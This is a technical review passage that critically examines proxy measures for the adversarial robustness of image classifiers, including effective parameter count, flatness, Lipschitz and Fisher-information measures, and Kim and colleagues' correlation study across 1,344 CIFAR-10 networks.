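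These two families could have shown what N_eff adds to parameter count. Within each of the other families, N_eff fell as the networks grew and larger networks tended to be more robust, so either number could explain the trend. In the ResNets on ImageNet and the VGGs, N_eff stayed roughly constant or followed no clear pattern as size changed, so the two numbers gave different predictions. Khachaturov and Mullins write at one point that the robustness of these families tends to follow their N_eff, but they later list the same families as the main exceptions under AutoAttack. They report no correlation coefficient for any of these plots, so it is hard to say how often comparing N_eff would identify the more robust of two networks.

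Another problem is that Khachaturov and Mullins report AutoAttack results as top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five highest scores. Random guessing achieves 50% on CIFAR-10 by this standard. AutoAttack is designed only to push the right class out of first place, so that class may easily remain second. A trend in top-5 accuracy is therefore weak evidence about robust accuracy, which requires the right class to stay first.

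Khachaturov and Mullins also computed the Hessian on test data, whereas Maddox and colleagues had used training data. A trained network is near a minimum of the training loss but not necessarily of the test loss, so negative eigenvalues are more of a concern. Part of the Hessian also depends on the network's errors, so N_eff on test data may partly reflect how accurate the network is on clean pictures. Clean accuracy ranked networks almost as well as RDI on two datasets, so a new measure should have to do better than it. Khachaturov and Mullins do not compare N_eff with clean accuracy.

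### Networks after adversarial training

The second experiment has clearer results. Khachaturov and Mullins used three designs, ResNet-18, WideResNet-28 and WideResNet-34, and four training methods: ordinary training, adversarial training, TRADES and MART, another variant of adversarial training. They combined these methods with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also disturbs the weights during training, and in some cases with extra training data. In nearly all cases, plain ordinary training gave the highest N_eff. These are the average reductions relative to the baseline:

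| Network | AWP | AWP and extra data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 24.0% | 29.3% |
| WideResNet-28 | 23.2% | 30.4% |
| WideResNet-34 | 19.1% | 31.3% |

A reduction from AWP is expected, because the method trains the network to keep its loss low when its weights change, and N_eff measures how sharply the loss curves as they change. The extra data lowered N_eff further, although in MacKay's account more training data should determine more parameters and so raise it. The two are compatible because Khachaturov and Mullins measured curvature on a test set, which stays the same size, but their version of N_eff therefore no longer counts the parameters that the training data determined.

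Khachaturov and Mullins then fitted a straight line relating N_eff to relative accuracy for each design. A 10-point drop in N_eff was associated with a rise of about 5.5 percentage points in relative accuracy. For a network with 85% clean accuracy, that is about 4.7 more points of robust accuracy. The slope depends on the units of N_eff, and they state neither z nor the number of eigenvalues they used, so another team could not apply the slope to its own networks.

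The lowest R², for WideResNet-34, was 0.73, meaning that the fitted line accounts for 73% of the variation in relative accuracy. This is a strong fit, but they had first removed outliers, which they describe as mainly poorly pre-trained models, and they do not say how many. Four training methods with three settings each give only twelve combinations per design, so removing two or three points could change R² considerably.

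The fit may also come mostly from the difference between ordinary and adversarial training, which can inflate R² as it does Kendall's τ. In a hypothetical set of five networks, one is trained ordinarily and has an N_eff of 90 and a relative accuracy of 5%. The other four are adversarially trained and cover every combination of an N_eff of 60 or 70 and a relative accuracy of 50% or 60%. Among those four, N_eff is unrelated to robustness, and R² is zero. Over all five, R² is 0.79, higher than the lowest value in the real experiment.

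The real data may not look like this example, and a relation could also exist among the adversarially trained networks. Fitting the line again without the ordinary networks would test this, but Khachaturov and Mullins do not report that fit.

They acknowledge that N_eff is an imperfect predictor and suggest combining it with measures such as flatness and boundary thickness. They have no evidence of causation, no results for larger networks, and no explanation for the ResNet and VGG exceptions. They leave vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, to future work. The manuscript's header marks it as a submission to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, and no other group appears to have published a replication.

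A later paper, *GRAPE* (2026), uses a related idea but does not test this claim. It describes a method that enlarges a network during adversarial training. The method computes effective rank, a soft count of the dimensions that the network's internal features occupy, on adversarial examples, and uses it to identify which blocks are short of capacity and should grow. Effective rank concerns the features, while N_eff concerns the loss's curvature in the parameters, so a success for one would not confirm the other.

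### One function with two values of N_eff

Comparing N_eff between a ResNet and a VGG breaks Maddox and colleagues' first condition, the same parameterization. A model with two parameters is enough to show the consequence. Let the model be f = a·b·x, and fit it to a single data point with x = 1 and y = 1, using half the squared error as the loss. Any a and b whose product is 1 fit perfectly. At such a point, the Hessian is

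$$\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1 \\ 1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². With z = 1, this gives

| a | b | Function | Largest eigenvalue | N_eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | f = x | 2 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.1 | f = x | 100.01 | 0.99 |

The two models give the same output for every input, including every adversarial one, so they are equally robust. Their N_eff differs by nearly half because it also depends on which values of a and b produce those outputs.

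The same thing can happen in real networks. In a network with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, we can multiply one layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10 without changing any output. If we double the weights just before batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size, the output also stays the same, but the curvature along those weights falls to a quarter. With z = 1, a direction that contributed 0.5 to N_eff then contributes 0.2.

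Because training influences these scales, networks of the same design trained with the same recipe probably end up with similar ones. This may be why N_eff worked well within Maddox and colleagues' experiments. Networks from different families, or trained with recipes that penalize large weights to different degrees, need not have similar scales.

The second condition, low training loss, may not hold when we compare ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training usually makes a network fit the clean training images less closely, so the two kinds of network often differ in training loss as well as robustness. The evidence that N_eff tracks test loss comes from networks that fit the training data equally well, so it doesn't apply to pairs that differ in training loss.

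### Curvature in the parameters and changes to the pixels

N_eff describes what happens when the parameters change and the inputs stay fixed, whereas an attacker changes only the inputs. In some models, the effects of these two kinds of change are unrelated. For example, if a model outputs a weighted sum of its inputs and its loss is half the squared error, the Hessian contains only products of input values, not the weights. Two such models evaluated on the same pictures therefore always have the same N_eff. But if one has weights ten times as large as the other's, an attacker with a fixed ℓ∞ budget can shift its output ten times as far.

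For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the curvature also depends on confidence. In a weighted-sum classifier with two classes, each picture's contribution to the Hessian is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen class. Doubling all the weights leaves every answer the same, with or without an attack, so robustness does not change. But it raises a confidence of 90% to about 98.8%, which divides that picture's contribution by about 7.5 and lowers N_eff.

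These simple models show that lower N_eff does not always mean greater robustness. Experiments are needed to determine whether the two are correlated in the deep networks people train in practice, and a correlation found under one training recipe may not hold under another.

### The Fisher-based effective dimension

Other researchers have proposed ways of counting active parameters that depend less on how someone writes the model down. Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *Effective dimension of machine learning models*, use the Fisher information matrix, which describes how much a model's predicted probabilities change when its parameters change. Its eigenvalues are never negative, so the count cannot go wrong in the way that N_eff can. Their local effective dimension averages over a small ball around the trained parameters. If the matrix hardly varies within the ball, the measure is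 approximately

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\log(1+\kappa\lambda_i)}{\log\kappa}, \qquad \kappa=\frac{\gamma n}{2\pi\log n}$$

Here n is the number of data points, γ is a constant of at most 1, and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues after rescaling so that they average 1. With n = 60,000 and γ = 1, κ is about 868. An eigenvalue of 1 then contributes 1, an eigenvalue of 0.01 contributes 0.34, and one of 0.0001 contributes 0.01.

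The rescaling removes any factor common to all the eigenvalues. In the a·b·x example with Gaussian noise, the only nonzero eigenvalue becomes 2 in both versions, so the measure is nearly the same for both. The rescaling does not remove factors that affect only some directions. Suppose a model contains two independent copies of the example. The measure is about 2.2 if both copies use a = b = 1, but falls to about 1.8 if one copy switches to a = 10 and b = 0.1, even though the model still computes the same function.

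Abbas and colleagues prove that their measure bounds the gap between training and test error under certain assumptions. They also tested it on networks with two hidden layers, using MNIST and CIFAR-10, but did not attack any of the networks. Both the measure and the error gap fell as the networks grew, and both rose as they replaced more of the training labels with random ones. The drop with network size is less impressive because they divided the measure by the parameter count. A network with 25,000 active parameters out of 100,000 scores 0.25, and one with 50,000 out of a million scores 0.05, even though it has more active parameters.

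### The local learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, propose a measure that avoids the Hessian. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Take all the parameters near the trained ones whose loss is at most c higher, and let V(c) be the volume of that region. As c shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks roughly as a power of c:

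$$V(c)\propto c^{\Lambda}$$

The exponent Λ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss is w² for a single parameter w, the region where the loss is below c has width 2√c, so Λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2c^(1/4) and Λ is 1/4. In the second case the Hessian at w = 0 is zero, so N_eff would be zero, just as it would be if w had no effect on the loss.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) credits Lau and colleagues with a proof that Λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates near the trained parameters. Λ therefore passes the test that N_eff failed. For the a·b·x model, Λ is 1/2 both at a = b = 1 and at a = 10, b = 0.1.

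A drawback of this independence is that the exact coefficient Λ doesn't reflect how strong the curvature is, even where that might matter. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) points out that Λ equals N/2 if the loss curves in all N directions, however weakly. For the five eigenvalues from 0.01 to 100, Λ is 2.5, which happens to equal N_eff with z = 1. Multiplying all five by 10 raises N_eff to 3.5 but leaves Λ at 2.5.

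Researchers estimate Λ by letting the parameters move randomly around their trained values and recording how much the loss rises, which can take many passes over the data. The usual procedure also pulls the parameters back towards their starting point. It measures that pull in the original coordinates, so the estimate can depend on the parameterization even though Λ does not. The online essay *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it* argues that, except in special cases, the estimated value mostly does not capture the geometry that the theory describes.

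The evidence on robustness comes from an informal project, *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Singular Learning Theory*. It mainly used artificial 3×3-pixel images in three classes and small networks with one to three hidden layers of 8 to 128 units. The coefficient per parameter was highest after ordinary training, lower after adversarial training, and lowest when adversarial training followed ordinary training. PGD attacks also succeeded less often against networks with a lower coefficient, and this correlation was statistically significant in most cases. The project calculated the correlation separately for each kind of training, so the difference between ordinary and adversarial training cannot explain it.

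Other results from the project fit less well. During longer training on the artificial pictures, robustness fell while the coefficient hardly changed. Calculated for separate layers, the coefficient correlated with attack success in the input and output layers but not in the hidden ones. Some estimates for individual pictures were negative, which is impossible for a true coefficient, and the plots omit them.

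## Measuring slope and flatness

Slope measures concern changes to a network's input, and flatness measures concern changes to its parameters. Slope is more directly related to robustness because an attacker changes only the input. A network can be flat in one sense but not the other. When Yu, Qin and colleagues (2019) plotted the loss of a ResNet in *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, it had a flat minimum as they varied the parameters but rose and fell sharply as they varied the input image.

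### The norm of the input gradient

The input gradient ∇ₓL, which PGD follows, can also give a score. The tester runs a labelled picture through the network, works backwards from the loss to get the gradient at the pixels, and computes its norm, or size. The network's score is the average norm over a set of pictures, and a lower score should mean a more robust network.

The choice of norm depends on the attacker's budget. If the loss were linear near the picture, the largest rise within the budget would be

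$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1\ \text{ for an } \ell_\infty \text{ budget},\qquad \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2\ \text{ for an } \ell_2 \text{ budget}$$

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. Suppose all 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 picture are 0.01 or −0.01. The predicted rise is then about 0.96 for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and about 0.28 for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

This measure takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network per picture, about as much work as a single PGD step. The tester needs labelled pictures and access to the network's gradients.

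### Local Lipschitz estimates

A gradient describes the slope only at the picture itself. The local Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere within a radius r of it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, define it for a network's class scores f as

$$L(x) = \sup_{\|\xi-x\|_2<r}\ \|J_f(\xi)\|_2$$

The Jacobian J_f(ξ) contains the gradient of every class score at the point ξ, and its norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a small change in the input. To estimate L(x), the tester samples random points within the radius, as CLEVER does, and keeps the largest norm. This can only underestimate L(x). The method needs no labels, and the amount of computation grows with the number of points.

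The original CLEVER sampled 512,000 points per picture. Zhang and colleagues computed a simplified version from 100 points within an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, and they took the gradient at the picture itself as L(x). Their pictures were 224 pixels on a side, so a change of 8/255 to every value has an ℓ2 length of about 12. If both calculations use the same pixel scale, an attacker allowed to make that change can go more than 100 times as far from the picture as the sampled points.

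Slope alone also leaves out the network's lead for its chosen class, which CLEVER takes into account. If a network's lead is 2 and shrinks by at most 1 per unit of change in the input, the input is at least 2 units from the decision boundary. If a second network's lead is 20 and shrinks by at most 5 per unit, the input is at least 4 units from the boundary, even though the second network is steeper. Ranking the two networks by slope alone would put them in the wrong order.

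### How a small gradient can hide a large rise in loss

The cross-entropy gradient nearly vanishes where a network is confident and right, which makes the input-gradient norm misleading and causes the same problem for PGD. With two classes, if the correct class's logit leads by m, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Suppose the lead is 20 and an attacker can reduce it steadily to −20 within the budget. At the original image, the loss rises by only about 2 × 10⁻⁹ per unit of lead lost, so the gradient gives a predicted total rise of about 8 × 10⁻⁸. The loss actually rises by 20, and the network gives the wrong answer.

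Some defences rely on this effect. Yu and colleagues tested defensive distillation and gradient inhibition, which both make the input gradient vanish. Defensive distillation trains a network on another network's softened probabilities. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under two 30-step attacks, one using cross-entropy and the other Carlini and Wagner's loss, which compares class scores directly.

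| Training | PGD with cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Defensive distillation | 72.3% | 0.0% |
| Gradient inhibition | 79.7% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training | 39.6% | 38.7% |

The two middle networks would look safest if judged by their small cross-entropy loss gradients, though they have almost no robustness. The gradient of the score difference avoids this problem but has another, because multiplying all scores by 100 makes that gradient 100 times larger without changing any answer.

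### Removing the scale of the scores

Yu and colleagues propose a measure that this multiplication does not change. They divide each class score by the largest absolute score, add 1, and then divide by the total so that the results sum to 1. For example, scores of 10, −5 and 0 become 0.57, 0.14 and 0.29, and so do scores of 1,000, −500 and 0.

They then search the budget for the change δ that most alters these normalized predictions P:

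$$\psi(x) = \frac{1}{\max_{\delta}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(x),\,P(x+\delta)\big)}$$

The KL divergence D_KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, so a higher ψ should mean a more robust network. For comparison, they computed sharpness in input space, which rises with the increase in loss within a small neighbourhood of the picture, and multiplied or divided the last layer's weights and biases by 100:

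| Network and measure | Original | × 100 | ÷ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, input sharpness | 22.7 | 109.6 | 0.095 |
| Adversarially trained, input sharpness | 0.43 | 3.20 | 0.004 |
| Ordinary, ψ | 58.3 | 59.5 | 57.9 |
| Adversarially trained, ψ | 182.5 | 183.1 | 177.4 |

Dividing the ordinary network's scores by 100 makes that network look less sharp than the adversarially trained one but hardly changes its ψ. The distilled network's ψ was 60.5, close to the ordinary network's 58.3.

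But the normalization does not remove every irrelevant difference. Adding 100 to all scores leaves the answers and the usual predicted probabilities the same, but it makes the normalized predictions nearly equal. If an attack changes the scores from 10, −5 and 0 to −5, 10 and 0, ψ is about 1.7, but adding 100 to all of these scores raises it to about 600.

ψ also did poorly at ranking networks trained the same way. Yu and colleagues compared three designs on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training, after adversarial training, and after gradient regularization, which penalizes steep input gradients. Within each design, ψ rose with accuracy under attack. But among the six pairs of different designs with the same defence, ψ agreed with accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner loss in only one, although some of the accuracy gaps were below half a point.

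Computing ψ requires a search similar to an attack, and this search can miss the worst change. It takes less computation mainly because it uses fewer images. With 1,000 images, estimates from different batches differed by less than 10% on MNIST and less than 5% on CIFAR-10.

### The Fisher-information measure

Zhang and colleagues' own measure uses a Fisher information matrix, as Abbas and colleagues' effective dimension does, but with respect to the input instead of the parameters:

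$$F(x) = \sum_{k} p_k\, g_k\, g_k^{\top}, \qquad g_k = \nabla_x \log p_k$$

Here p_k is the predicted probability of class k, and g_k is the gradient of its logarithm with respect to the picture. For a small change δ to the picture, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½δᵀF(x)δ. The largest eigenvalue of F(x) therefore measures how much a small change can shift the predictions in the worst direction. One version of the score averages this eigenvalue over the pictures, so a lower score should mean a more robust network. Another averages its reciprocal, so a higher score should mean a more robust network.

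The full matrix would be enormous for a large picture, but it has at most K nonzero eigenvalues, where K is the number of classes. The tester therefore computes one gradient per class and combines them into a K × K matrix with the same largest eigenvalue. For ten classes, this means ten gradients per picture and a 10 × 10 matrix. The pictures don't need labels.

Zhang and colleagues prove the bound

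$$\|F(x)\|_2\ \le\ 2\,\max_k\, p_k(1-p_k)\ \|J_f(x)\|_2^2$$

The main text of their paper leaves out the 2, and without it the bound can fail when two classes are equally likely. If the scores have a gentle slope at the picture, the correct version guarantees that the predictions are insensitive to very small changes, but not that the answer stays the same for every change within a budget of 8/255.

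They also multiply bounds for each layer to derive a theoretical ranking of designs, from least to most robust: DenseNet-121, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ViT-B-16, a vision transformer. But these bounds depend on the weights, so the formulas don't establish a ranking by design alone. If every weight matrix had a norm of 1, for example, the bound on the Jacobian would be 1 for VGG-16, about 2,000 for ResNet-18, 160 million for ViT-B-16 and 3 × 10¹⁷ for DenseNet-121, which would rank VGG-16 as the most robust.

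The experiments covered these four designs and datasets including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST, ImageNet and chest X-rays, though not every combination. Zhang and colleagues used 500 pictures per test and ran PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks for 20 steps each, with a budget of 8/255 for PGD. These are the results for CIFAR-10 networks trained on Carlini–Wagner adversarial examples, where a lower number is better in every column:

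| Network | Average largest eigenvalue | PGD success | Carlini–Wagner success |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.09 | 56.0% | 14.3% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 97.0% | 39.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 89.2% | 23.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.18 | 94.8% | 54.6% |

Ranking the networks by the eigenvalue agrees with PGD on four of the six pairs and with the Carlini–Wagner attack on five. The reciprocal version matches the Carlini–Wagner order exactly. Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because the networks had been trained against a different attack. This is a weak reason, since a measure of robustness should also account for attacks not used in training.

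The paper's abstract claims a strong correlation with adversarial vulnerability, but the reported coefficients compare the reciprocal measure with a gradient-based Lipschitz estimate across the images for one network. The Pearson correlations were 0.84 to 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.80 to 0.88 on MNIST. Both quantities come from the same gradients, so a close relation is unsurprising and does not show that either one predicts successful attacks.

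Other results suggest that the eigenvalue is an imperfect measure of robustness. Adversarial training lowered ResNet-18's average eigenvalue by 66%, but the PGD success rate fell by only 13%, to 86.7%. The eigenvalue can also change when robustness does not, because it falls as the model's confidence rises. A linear two-class model with a lead of 5 and a slope of 10 has an eigenvalue of 0.66. Multiplying all its scores by 4 makes the eigenvalue about 200,000 times smaller but leaves the distance to the boundary at 0.5. The reciprocal version is especially sensitive to pictures the model classifies confidently. If three pictures have eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 0.0001, the average reciprocal is 3,334, almost all of it from the last picture.

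The measure also didn't save computing time. On CIFAR-100 it took 3.2 times as long as the PGD attack for ResNet-18 and 1.3 times as long for ViT-B-16. A version that uses only the network's outputs was faster than PGD for ResNet-18, but it tries random directions, which rarely come close to the worst one. Its estimates were about 230 times lower than the gradient-based ones on CIFAR-100 and about 1,000 times lower on the X-rays.

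Zhang and colleagues say they aim to capture relative trends and help explain why a network is vulnerable, and do not offer absolute rankings under the strongest attacks. They did not run AutoAttack, and they leave the leading RobustBench models to future work. The evidence for relative trends is also limited, because it comes from four networks whose ranking depends on the attack.

### Worst-case sharpness and average flatness

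Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in loss that a small change to the parameters can cause. Average flatness is the typical rise under random changes, so despite its name, a lower value means a flatter loss. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) uses a related measure, the average loss under Gaussian changes to the parameters. This measure does not subtract the original loss, so a high loss alone can make a network look sharp.

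Stutz and colleagues adapted both ideas to adversarial robustness by using the robust loss, which is the highest loss an attacker can cause within the budget. Writing this as L_rob(w) for weights w, the two measures are

$$\text{average} = E_{\nu}\big[L_{\mathrm{rob}}(w+\nu)\big]-L_{\mathrm{rob}}(w),\qquad \text{worst} = \max_{\nu}\,L_{\mathrm{rob}}(w+\nu)-L_{\mathrm{rob}}(w)$$

In each layer, the change ν may be at most a fraction ξ of the size of the weights. If a layer's weights have length 20 and ξ = 0.5, its change can have length up to 10. This limit scales with the weights, so the rescalings that altered N_eff in the a·b·x example do not alter these measures.

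In *Supplementary Material for Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele calculate average flatness by drawing ten random weight changes with ξ = 0.5 and attacking the network again after each one, using 20 steps of PGD. They then subtract the robust loss of the unchanged network, which they estimate with ten 20-step runs. For worst-case flatness, they search for the weight change and the picture changes together, with a much smaller ξ of 0.003. Both calculations use 1,000 labelled test pictures.

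Average flatness therefore takes about 400 attack steps per picture. Half of these steps are enough to compute the robust loss, so using the measure doesn't avoid the work of attacking a network. It could help explain why some networks are more robust than others.

### Flatness among adversarially trained networks

Stutz and colleagues mainly compared ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They varied the training with TRADES, MART, AWP, extra unlabelled images, weight decay, label noise, different activation functions and other changes. They also included models from RobustBench.

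The Pearson correlation between average flatness and robust loss was 0.85, so flatter networks generally had a lower robust loss. Measuring flatness on the clean loss instead gave a correlation of only 0.27. The relation with robust loss also appeared for other values of ξ from 0.25 to 1, and a weaker one appeared for flatness measured on training images. Within a single training run, the loss became less flat as robust overfitting set in, and stopping early gave a flatter and more robust network.

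The relation was less clear for worst-case flatness. One problem was that its value varied between training runs. Retraining the baseline with the same recipe changed it from 6.49 to 5.1. The relation was stronger with a very small ξ, but AWP was an outlier even though it trains explicitly for flatness under adversarial weight changes.

These correlations concern robust loss, which differs from robust accuracy. Stutz and colleagues found that label smoothing, which trains a network towards less extreme probabilities, reduced robust loss without a similar reduction in robust error. Some of the 0.85 may also reflect differences in the scale of the scores instead of robustness. Doubling the last layer's weights and biases doubles every score without changing any answer. On attacked pictures that the network gets badly wrong, the loss is close to the wrong class's lead over the correct one, so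 both the robust loss and the measured rise roughly double.

Large scores can also make an overfitted network look flat. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) considers small networks that fit all their training labels, including wrong ones. As the scores grow without limit, the training loss approaches zero and becomes arbitrarily flat. Gradient descent did not reach such solutions in the paper's experiments, especially with many training points. Flatness therefore does not guarantee generalization, but it may still be informative in practice.

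### Minimum sharpness

Stutz and colleagues also showed why the largest Hessian eigenvalue is a poor measure of flatness. Doubling the weights of their baseline's convolutional layers lowered the eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505, and halving them raised it to 7,936. Neither change had much effect on the predictions, because batch normalization follows each of these layers. The eigenvalue also did not correlate with robustness across their networks.

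Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Minimum sharpness*, deal with the problem by considering every way of rescaling a network's layers that leaves its function unchanged. They define the network's sharpness as the smallest Hessian trace among these versions. For a fully connected ReLU network with D layers and no bias terms, it is

$$\mathrm{MS} = D\left(\prod_{d=1}^{D}\mathrm{Tr}(H_d)\right)^{1/D}$$

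where Tr(H_d) is the part of the trace that belongs to layer d. If two layers have traces of 100 and 1, the ordinary total is 101 and the minimum sharpness is 2√100 = 20. Rescaling the layers so that their traces become 10 and 10 lowers the total to 20 and leaves the minimum sharpness at 20.

Ibayashi and colleagues found a way to compute the trace without building the Hessian, using one gradient per class plus one more. For 1,000 images and a small convolutional network, this took 0.33 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for a direct calculation.

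The formula corrects only for rescalings in which the layers' factors multiply to 1. With batch normalization, one layer can be rescaled alone without changing the network's output, so doubling that layer's weights still lowers the minimum sharpness. Ibayashi and colleagues tested minimum sharpness on MNIST networks trained with different shares of random labels and found that it rose with the gap between training and test accuracy. They did not attack the networks, so this is evidence only about ordinary generalization.

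### Relative flatness and a failed certificate

*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2021) proposes another measure that aims to solve the rescaling problem. It combines the curvature of the loss with the size of a layer's weights. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examines a simpler upper bound that researchers use in its place for the last layer:

$$B = \|W\|_F^2\,\|h\|_2^2\,\big(1-\|p\|_2^2\big)$$

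W is the matrix of the last layer's weights, with one row per class; h is the list of the layer's input features; p is the list of predicted probabilities; and ‖W‖²_F is the sum of the squared weights.

Adding the same vector to every row of W changes all class scores by the same amount, so the predictions stay the same, but B can grow without limit. For example, with one feature and two classes, weights of 1 and −1 have a sum of squares of 2. Adding 10 to both gives 11 and 9, with a sum of squares of 202, which multiplies B by 101. Opazo fixes this by subtracting the average row before computing B, which gives the smallest value among these equivalent versions of W. The original relative flatness measure does not need this fix for the last layer.

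Walter and colleagues used the bound in 2026 to certify robustness. The last layer links flatness to robustness because it multiplies weights by features, so a change in the features can have the same effect as a change in the weights. Their certificate uses curvature to bound how much the loss can rise. They leave out the slope, reasoning that it is zero at a minimum of the training loss.

Opazo shows that this step is wrong, because only the average slope over the training data has to be zero. In his counterexample, three training points have the same input, 1, but two belong to the first class and one to the second. The best classifier gives the first class a probability of 2/3, so none of the points has zero slope. Changing the input of a point in the first class from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232, more than 210 times the 0.000011 that the certificate allows.

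The error also matters in trained networks. In each of five CIFAR-10 ResNets, Opazo moved the last-layer features of 2,048 test images in the direction that raises the loss fastest. When the features moved by up to 0.3% of their length, the loss rose by more than the curvature-only estimate in every case.

His repaired bound adds the slope back, and it held in all 71,680 tests. For the smallest changes it was about 4% too high, but for changes of 1% it was typically 38 times too high. It also applies to changes in the features, not the pixels. To turn it into a guarantee against an attacker, the tester needs a reliable Lipschitz bound on how much the features can change when the picture does, which random sampling cannot provide.

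## Testing whether a measure predicts robustness

To test a proxy measure, researchers compute it for a set of networks, attack the same networks, and check how well the results agree. The agreement depends on the measure, the networks in the set, and the robustness figure the researchers try to predict. Kim and colleagues provide evidence on the last two. They computed many measures for the same 1,344 networks and compared them with two robustness figures.

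### How Kim and colleagues built their test

Kim and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and varied eight settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-10, WideResNet-34-10 |
| Training method | Ordinary, adversarial, TRADES, MART |
| Attack steps during training | 1, 10 |
| Optimizer | Plain gradient descent, AWP |
| Pictures per batch | 32, 64, 128, 256 |
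| Random crops and flips | No, yes |
| Extra training data | No, yes |
| Early stopping | No, yes |

Ordinary training has no attack steps, so there are seven combinations of method and steps. This gives 3 × 7 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 1,344 networks, of which 192 had ordinary training.

For each network, they computed 17 measures on the training images, and eight of these again on attacked versions of them. They used training data because a theory of generalization should predict performance on new data from what is known at the end of training. They measured robust accuracy with ten-step PGD because AutoAttack would have taken at least a year on six graphics cards.

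To check whether the weaker attack mattered, they computed the robust generalization gap with both attacks for 30 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Plotted against each other, the two gaps fell almost on a straight line for all but two networks. This is reassuring for published networks, but the check included none of the 1,344 networks, 576 of which were trained only against one-step attacks.

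### Two averages and Simpson's paradox

A single τ over all 1,344 networks mixes the effects of all eight settings. Jiang and colleagues had proposed a finer score in 2020 for ordinary generalization, and Kim and colleagues added another. For a setting k, the two scores are

$$\psi_k = \underset{\text{other settings}}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \tau(\text{networks differing only in } k),\qquad \pi_k = \underset{\text{values of } k}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \tau(\text{all networks with that value})$$

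When k is the architecture, one computes ψ by comparing three networks that share every other setting and averaging over the 448 such trios. To get π, one computes τ among all 448 ResNet-18s, then among the 448 networks of each of the other two architectures, and averages the three results.

ψ can mislead because of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups vanishes or reverses when the groups are pooled. Take four imaginary networks:

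| Extra data | Batch size | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 32 | 1 | 40 points |
| No | 256 | 2 | 45 points |
| Yes | 32 | 5 | 10 points |
| Yes | 256 | 6 | 15 points |

When only the batch size changes, the network with the higher measure always has the larger gap, so ψ for batch size is 1. But in the four pairs that differ in extra data, the network with the higher measure has the smaller gap. Over all six pairs, τ is 2/6 − 4/6, or −0.33. Anyone who relied on ψ to compare two of these networks would be wrong for four of the six pairs.

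The product of spectral norms, one of the real measures, behaved like this. It describes how much a network's layers together could amplify an input. Its ψ with the gap was slightly positive, from 0.02 to 0.17, for each of the seven settings other than architecture, but its τ over all networks was −0.13. Another measure, which multiplies the overall sizes of the layers' weights, ranged from about 50 to 100 on a log scale for ResNet-18 and from about 140 to 200 for WideResNet-28-10. Its τ with the gap was 0.18 over all networks but averaged 0.37 within a single architecture.

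Kim and colleagues also object that ψ varies too much between groups to reveal a trend. Part of that variation follows from how ψ is calculated. The number of attack steps has only two values, so each group contains two networks and its τ can only be 1 or −1. For the average loss on attacked training pictures, ψ for attack steps was −0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.51. Any set of 1s and −1s that averages −0.86 has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.86²), or 0.51. To produce that average, about 93% of the groups must have had a τ of −1, so the result was consistent despite the large standard deviation.

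ψ is still the right score for someone who plans to change one setting and leave the rest alone. π is closer to what someone comparing varied networks needs, but it fixes only one setting and pools the other seven, so the paradox can return inside each group.

### The gap and robust accuracy give different verdicts

The main text of the paper compares the measures with the robust generalization gap. An appendix repeats the comparison with robust accuracy on test pictures. These are the values of τ over all the networks:

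| Measure | Gap | Test robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability margin on attacked pictures | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Parameter count | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Average flatness | −0.36 | −0.42 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.42 | −0.17 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.02 |

The probability margin is the probability of the right class minus the highest probability among the wrong ones. In about 90% of pairs, the network with the larger margin on attacked training pictures had the larger robust generalization gap, which is worse. But it also had the higher test robust accuracy in about 80% of pairs. Kim and colleagues conclude from the gap that increasing the margin beyond a certain point harms robust generalization. A reader who looked only at test robust accuracy would conclude that larger margins are better.

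The local Lipschitz estimate and average flatness raise the same problem. Networks with a lower Lipschitz estimate or a flatter loss tended to be more robust on test images but also to have larger gaps. A higher input-gradient norm was correlated with a smaller gap but also, more weakly, with lower robust accuracy.

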